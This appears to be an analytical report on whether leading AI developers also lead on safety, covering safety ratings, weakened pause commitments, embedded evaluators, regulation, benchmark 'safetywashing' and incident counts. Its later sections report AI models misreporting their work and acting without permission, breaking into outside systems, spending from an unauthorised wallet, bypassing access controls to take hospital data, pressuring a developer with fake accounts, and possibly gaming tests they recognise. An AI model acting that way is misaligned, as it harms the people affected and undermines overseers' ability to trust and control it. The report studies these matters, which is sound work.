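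The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a more independent comparison. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Not all of the fall came from companies becoming more secretive, because the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

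IBM led the 2025 edition with 95 points, although it is far from the frontier in capability. Openness about training data may be easier for a company with fewer secrets to protect. The result weakens any general claim that the most capable companies are the most responsible, but it has little bearing on tests for dangerous abilities, which matter more for the strongest models.

### Objections to the ratings

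The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index may reward companies for describing their safety work as much as for doing it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. It therefore chooses indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences. Its web page also suggests ways companies could raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. A company could follow that advice without spending much on safety.

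Disclosure doesn't explain the whole link. The current harms domain depends least on what companies publish about themselves, because it includes outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Its correlation with the ECI is 0.89, almost the same as the 0.91 for information sharing. But bigger companies face more lawsuits and press coverage, so reported incidents are not a neutral measure either.

Larger companies can hire more people to write frameworks, answer questions and deal with outside testers. The institute replies that it holds every company to the same standards regardless of size or location. This makes the grades consistent but doesn't remove the advantage of having more staff. Meta and xAI show that resources aren't enough for a good grade. It is harder to tell whether resources are necessary, because the index includes no small company with excellent safety practice, and the way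 it selects companies makes it unlikely to find one.

Some of the raters have strong views about AI risk. David Krueger, a panel member, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell thinks the race for capability has become more extreme. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

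General pessimism among the graders would lower every grade and leave the ranking unchanged. A bias towards companies that talk about existential risk could change the ranking, and would help Anthropic and hurt Mistral. A partial check for this bias is to leave out the existential safety domain and average the letter grades in the other five. The ranking then stays the same except that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai, which raises the correlation with the ECI to 0.97.

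The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading. A reviewer who already thought of Anthropic as the careful company might have graded it more leniently where the evidence was unclear, and outsiders cannot rule that out from the published grades.

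Reviewers from Western countries might also mark Chinese companies down for lacking the voluntary commitments that are common in America. To reduce this problem, the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Comparing only the five American-owned companies avoids the problem, and the correlation between their safety ratings and the ECI is 0.90.

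Survey participation is a more serious concern. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five of the nine places. Only one of the 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine gives this result, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Answering directly earns credit on one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers evidence they can't find elsewhere, such as internal whistleblowing policies. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer.

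The institute says that most of its evidence is public. The correlation with capability also remains positive within each group, at 0.90 among the five companies that answered the survey and 0.80 among the four that did not, though these groups are too small to be conclusive. Regrading all nine companies without the survey answers would show how much the answers affected the grades.

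## Whether safety practice keeps pace as capability grows

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have weakened their promises to pause development, but they now monitor their models more closely and give outsiders more access. Most of these improvements came after incidents or government pressure, so growing capability may have caused them only indirectly.

### What following one company can show

A comparison between companies mixes the effect of capability with the effects of their other differences. Anthropic may rate above Meta because its models are stronger, or because its founders cared more about safety from the start. Following Anthropic alone from 2023 to 2026 removes the second explanation, because it had the same founders throughout.

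Suppose that in any year

practice = fixed traits + b × capability + events,

where b is the improvement in practice that each point of capability brings. Subtracting one year from the next cancels the fixed traits:

change in practice = b × change in capability + change in events.

Events such as a new law or a public scare can still raise practice in the same year that capability grows. If they affect every company equally, comparing two companies' changes removes their effect too. For example, if company A gains 30 points of capability and 7 of practice, while company B gains 10 and 5, then b is (7 − 5)/(30 − 10) = 0.1, and events added 4 points of practice to each company.

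Real events rarely affect companies equally. A model that breaks into someone else's network puts more pressure on its own developer than on rivals. A company's traits can also change, as OpenAI's did when the leaders of its superalignment team left in 2024. Four companies with a few dated changes each provide too little data to estimate b, so any conclusion has to rest mostly on the order of events.

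### The record since 2023

| Date | Company | Capability | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | Models are mostly chat interfaces | First safety framework, with a promise to pause |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | First Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 | First safety framework |
| Feb 2025 | Meta | Llama 3 | First safety framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, a reasoning model | Allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival does without them |
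| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 may help people make biological weapons | Turns on stricter safeguards |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 | Adds manipulation to the dangers in its framework |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Expects new models to pose "high" risk | Plans an advisory council on frontier risk |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Models write code and act over many steps | Drops its promise to pause, adds regular risk reports |
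| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agrees to US government testing |
| First half of 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark takes it from last to fourth on the ECI | Safety rating rises, though reviewers find its pause promise weaker |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Astra may have "critical" cyber ability | Pauses some training, tightens security |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra outperforms earlier models | Shelves it |
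| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | AI-driven research takes about 12% of research compute | Admits outside evaluators |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Admits outside evaluators |

Anthropic's overall safety score barely changed between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The table suggests that the company loosened one kind of practice while tightening another, which a single score can hide.

### Promises to pause

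Anthropic used to describe its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund read this as an implied promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

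Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the general promise with three conditional ones. The first two concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed", "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
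| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead closely resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The promise does not require Anthropic to delay once a rival catches up, however dangerous Anthropic's models become.

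Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it could also do so if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considers meeting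 its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Another argument is that the old rules discouraged honesty, because a company that must pause after declaring a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but they accept this argument and prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker rules without the new reporting. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers simply regard the change as a broken commitment.

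The collective action argument doesn't explain everything that Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, whatever its rivals did. Such a promise would have tied its public promises to its safety investment.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but retreated from commitments about future ones. Version 3.0 turned its commitment to protect against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal risk category. Within months, hacking had become the most visible danger from frontier models, and Anthropic's proposal for a federal law now lists it among four catastrophic risks.

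OpenAI similarly loosened its rules. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed halting development or deployment as one possible response when safeguards weren't ready, and Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop developing models that posed a critical risk. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that all four companies had since weakened or dropped such commitments, and accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities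 grow*.

Promises to pause have therefore weakened while capability has grown. That doesn't prove the companies became less willing to stop, because no developer had publicly faced the hardest case, in which it can't build the required safeguards for its AI systems and its rivals keep developing theirs.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, although it had already loosened its written rules. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with critical cyber capabilities can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

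OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It then resumed smaller projects under stricter controls, but held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Before using the Astra model internally, OpenAI added an alignment test that can block internal use, and monitoring of the model's full record of actions and reasoning.

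The pause counts somewhat against the theory that competition always wins out over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. But the delay was short. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days. Releasing a model with that rating doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 rule, because OpenAI used to rate the risk left after safeguards and now rates capability separately.

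A more costly decision followed on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

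This is the best evidence in the record that a safety test can stop a more capable product. But an assistant that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve the model. OpenAI also gave up only one model and expected its successors to be stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). The day after the shelving, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

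Safety procedures have nevertheless expanded across the industry. Anthropic had the only safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. But it sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress, so these reports do more to increase openness than to provide independent control.

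### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside checks have risen the most, from a very low base. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its rules, they required an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version. None of its models met both conditions at the time, though Anthropic was already piloting outside reviews.

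In October 2026 Anthropic went further than its rules required by giving six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks. That comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

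OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's separate October assessment of Anthropic.

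These evaluators add more checks and a different kind of check. A tester who receives a finished model can find dangerous behaviour, but an evaluator inside the company may also see whether staff follow the monitoring rules. Both arrangements are voluntary and only weeks old, so neither yet provides evidence of what happens when an evaluator objects to a profitable release.

### Legal duties that depend on size

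Laws can require companies to do more on safety as their models become more capable, even if the companies' attitudes don't change. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic calculations.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
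| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure models | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act sets August 2026 for the start of enforcement |
| SB 53, frontier developers | A model above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Publish information about new models, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
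| Anthropic's proposed federal law | Above 10²⁵ FLOPs, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Also engage independent evaluators; government can block dangerous releases | Proposal only |

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just below the European threshold. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which exceeds only the European threshold. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, which exceeds both thresholds.

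Under these laws, a developer takes on new duties once, when it has grown past both thresholds, and growing another tenfold adds none. The laws can therefore help explain why large developers publish more than small ones, but not why Anthropic gets a better rating than Meta.

Penalties also differ in whether they grow with a company's revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be nearly $1 billion for a company that sustained that rate of revenue for a full year.

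The laws have already changed what companies publish. OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in use and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. A legal duty to publish a framework sets a minimum for disclosure, but SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so Anthropic was still able to drop its pause commitment two months after the law took effect.

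Governments can also act without a threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. The administration later reviewed a testing framework with several developers but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether stronger models face stricter tests.

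### The White House Accord

Unlike the European and Californian laws, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no size threshold. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting it into practice, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer of control | Deadline |
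|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, including against unintended hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

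*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so two signatories could meet the January deadline with very different controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have to change little under the Accord, since they already have safety teams and embedded evaluators. xAI would have to change much more, as the AI Safety Index found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. If all six signatories comply, safety practice will improve most at the companies where it is now worst, which will weaken the link between capability and safety practice among the six.

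### Before or after outside pressure

The timing of each change gives some indication of whether capability or pressure caused it.

| Change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| First safety frameworks, 2023–25 | Voluntary commitments and government summits, but no law requiring them |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025 | A threshold in its own framework |
| Weaker promises to pause, 2025–26 | Stronger competition and slow federal action on safety |
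| OpenAI's training pauses, August 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in OpenAI's own tests, after a summer of public incidents |
| The Accord | Disclosures of incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | The Accord's call for outside assessment, though Anthropic's review pilots were older |

Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the clearest case of greater capability leading directly to better safety practice. The company already had a written policy for what it would do if its models might help people make chemical or biological weapons. When it could no longer rule that out, it introduced filters, access controls and stronger security, though no law required this. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps those safeguards but no longer sets out progressively stricter ones for more capable models.

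In 2026, greater capability usually led to better safety practice by a less direct route. More capable models got into other organisations' systems, their developers had to disclose it, and tighter controls followed. A company following this pattern improves as its models grow stronger, but only after something has gone wrong. Its practice could stall or slip whenever capability grows without a public incident. In February 2026, before that summer's disclosures, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

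## Whether investment and good practice produce safer models

Developers with more computing power tend to have models that score better on standard safety tests. But many of these tests partly measure general ability, and stronger models do worse on some dangers. No published figure isolates how much safer a developer's spending or rules have made its models.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

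Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum, the capability score, captured 71% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
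3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

They repeated the third step with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models with known or estimated compute.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
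|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
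| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability more strongly than capability benchmarks correlate with each other on average (0.68). With 26 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.39 to be significant. The jailbreak correlation was weaker than that, so more capable models had no clear advantage in resisting jailbreaks, but the result doesn't show that they were worse.

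Companies with stronger models may also do more safety work, which could explain some of the high correlations. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, suggest this is not the main explanation. Among base models, capability still has a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA scores and 0.64 with MT-Bench scores.

### Why a rising score can't show separate progress

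Suppose that a model's score on a safety benchmark is

50 + 5 × capability + the gain from safety work.

A company's first model has a capability of 1 and gains 2 points from safety work, so it scores 57. Its next model has a capability of 4 and gains only 1 point, so it scores 71. The company can advertise a 14-point improvement in safety even though its safety work added half as many points as before. Ren and colleagues call this kind of claim "safetywashing", whether or not the company intends to mislead.

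A real example is the Brier score, which researchers use to judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lower scores are better. For a model that is equally confident in every answer,

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures misplaced confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives 99% confidence is overconfident, but gets a much better (lower) score of 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across the chat models, better Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

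The simplest remedy is to compare the same model with and without the safety work. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often dropped such controls in later work. They also found that Google DeepMind had presented one version of a bias test as a safety result, although scores on that version correlate with capability at 0.77 and the test's creators had included it only to check ordinary question answering.

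TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. If the benchmark measures something people want, the capability leader gets that benefit without spending anything extra on safety. But sycophancy and dangerous knowledge also increase with capability, so a company that makes its models stronger must do more safety work to keep its scores on them from getting worse.

### Newer tests of the same question

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and later results suggest a looser link between capability and safety. HELM Safety combines five tests, including ones for social bias, harmful requests and needless refusals. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it. These scores are probably too close together for the tests to separate the models reliably.

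The order can still be compared with the same companies' computing power and safety ratings. The table uses each company's best-scoring model from 2025 and compute ranks for December 2025.

| Company | Model | HELM Safety rank | Compute rank | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
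| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 3 | unknown | 8 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air | 6 | unknown | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 7 | unknown | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3 | 8 | unknown | not rated | 9 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Among the five companies with compute estimates, the correlation between compute and HELM Safety is 0.90. This correlation and the next few are calculated from the published rankings. It falls to 0.70 if OpenAI is represented by its newer GPT-5.1, which scores slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five companies are too few for either figure to be significant.

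The correlation between HELM Safety scores and the safety ratings rose from 0.45 with the winter 2025 ratings to 0.81 with the summer 2026 ratings, for the same eight companies and the same models. It rose because xAI dropped in the ranking and Alibaba moved up, which brought the ratings closer to the models' existing HELM Safety scores. The correlation doesn't show that good practice made the models safer, and some of it may arise because the index behind the ratings counts safety benchmarks among its indicators.

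A different test almost reverses xAI's position. On 6,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a beta version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of 26 models, at 22%. Among Anthropic's models, the smallest, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did best at 26%, compared with 46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three. Buyers could reasonably disagree about which company is safest, depending on whether they care more about made-up answers or harmful requests.

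### Missing results and trade-offs

Developers publish far fewer results on safety than on capability, so comparisons like these depend on outside testers. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. They had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability but only 5 of 63 for responsible AI, and three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

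Stanford HAI notes that developers run their own safety tests, but outsiders can seldom compare the results. This makes selective reporting easy, because a company can publish only the benchmark on which its model does well.

Even complete results might not be combined into a single safety score, because improving one property can worsen another. Stanford HAI describes three studies of this problem.

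- Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces. Adding noise during training protected people's privacy, but made the classifiers less fair and harder to explain, and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. No method improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together.
- Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models. GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on toxicity.
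- Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their records. In a test on Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data.

Most of this evidence comes from narrow tasks, and Cecchini and colleagues compared different models instead of changing one property of a single model. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that a frontier developer must choose between, for example, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. The hospital study also found that two encryption-based methods avoided its trade-off by keeping results fairer across hospitals, but they needed two to three times as much computing power. So richer developers may be able to avoid some trade-offs, if they choose to pay for the extra computing.

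### Low risk because the models are limited

Benchmarks test one behaviour at a time, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses more broadly whether its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

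Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so both its agreement and its criticism are limited evidence.

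A simple calculation shows why the reason for the low risk matters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is the product of the chances that a model could cause one, that it would try, and that nobody would stop it, then invented values of 1%, 10% and 50% give a risk of 0.05%. If capability grows until the first chance is 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%. Better alignment and safeguards would together have to cut the risk 50-fold to bring it back to 0.05%. The real task may be harder, since a more capable model may also be better at avoiding the safeguards.

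If a company's models are safe only because their capabilities are limited, the company loses that protection as the models improve, and the company with the most capable models loses it first. A developer with less capable models, meanwhile, can have a low-risk model without any safety effort. Companies that invest more in capability could therefore have both better safety practices and riskier models.

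There are early signs of this erosion. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent help with known chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk from AI speeding up its own development, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

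### Models that may recognise a test

Models may also behave better in tests because they notice they are being tested. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

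The disagreement affects every test described above. A model needs skill to notice that it is being tested, so greater capability could raise safety scores without making models safer in use. Training can have a similar effect. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute also finds that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

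### What incident counts can show

Incidents in the real world avoid some of these problems, but the number that becomes public depends on more than how models behave:

published incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share published.

Suppose two companies each run their agents 10 million times. Company A's agents cause one serious incident per million runs, and it finds and publishes 80% of them. Company B's agents cause three per million, and it finds and publishes 20%. A publishes 8 of its 10 incidents and B publishes 6 of its 30, so B looks safer although its agents cause serious incidents three times as often.

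OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. The total could reflect more use, more openness or worse behaviour, and each cause would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| More use | Incidents grow in step with the number of runs, so the rate per run stays flat |
| More candour or better detection | Old incidents surface after a new search or disclosure rule, minor cases make up more of the total, and the delay before discovery shrinks |
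| Worse behaviour | The rate per run rises under unchanged monitoring, and newer models do worse than older ones on the same tasks |

Candour and better detection explain at least part of the total. In September OpenAI published six incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, months before OpenAI found or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 26 June, for example, one model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this only in September. By contrast, an incident of 6 October was public within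 ten days.

The incidents cluster in May and June, which could be due to heavier use or a fault in training. OpenAI's candour would explain the clustering only if the company searched those months more thoroughly. In one case a model bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, after writing in its reasoning that this might be unethical. OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that graders that miss successful cheating reward it and make it more likely.

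The smaller number of incidents since June is weak evidence of improvement. OpenAI has stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, which should help. But if incidents still sometimes take two or three months to discover, some from August and September would not have appeared by mid-October.

Anthropic's experience shows how much an incident count depends on the search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a fourth, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan and one per 120 million in the second. A company could honestly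 publish either rate, but the first scan covered only tests in which Claude might have had internet access, while the second included a vast number of transcripts in which such an incident was much less likely.

Public databases have the same weakness on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, but its editors rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. In a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years.

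### Measures that developers could share

Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Some starting points exist. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. These measures would allow a fairer comparison of outcomes:

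| Missing measure | How it would work | Nearest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from safety work | Test the same model with and without its safety training, on tasks the developer hasn't seen | Ren and colleagues' advice to control for capability |
| Serious incidents per million agent runs | Use the same monitoring, severity scale and definition of a run at every company | METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was |
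| Cost of a successful jailbreak | Give the same testers a fixed budget to get the same harmful results from each model | The AILuminate jailbreak test, where nearly every system's score fell under attack |
| Share of planted misbehaviour caught | Insert hidden bad actions into agents' work and count how many the company's monitors flag | Companies' tests of their own monitors |
| Difference between tests and use | Compare behaviour on matched tasks in evaluations and in everyday work | Separate investigations of individual incidents |

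Some of these would need only more disclosure. The AILuminate jailbreak test already covers many systems, but its trial version identifies them only by number, so readers can't match the scores to companies.

The first measure would be the most useful for testing whether safety investment works. If nine developers published the gain for two new models a year, along with the safety compute used for each, researchers would have 36 results after two years, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.33 if the results were independent. It would take longer because models from the same company share staff and methods, so their results are not independent.

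## What the evidence means for the claim that capability leaders will lead in safety

The claim that capability leaders will lead in safety may mean that leaders do more on safety than others, that they do enough, or that becoming a leader makes a company or country safer. Most of the evidence is about the first meaning. Leading companies usually do more than other companies, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between capability and safety ratings, but there is no clear link among the leading countries.

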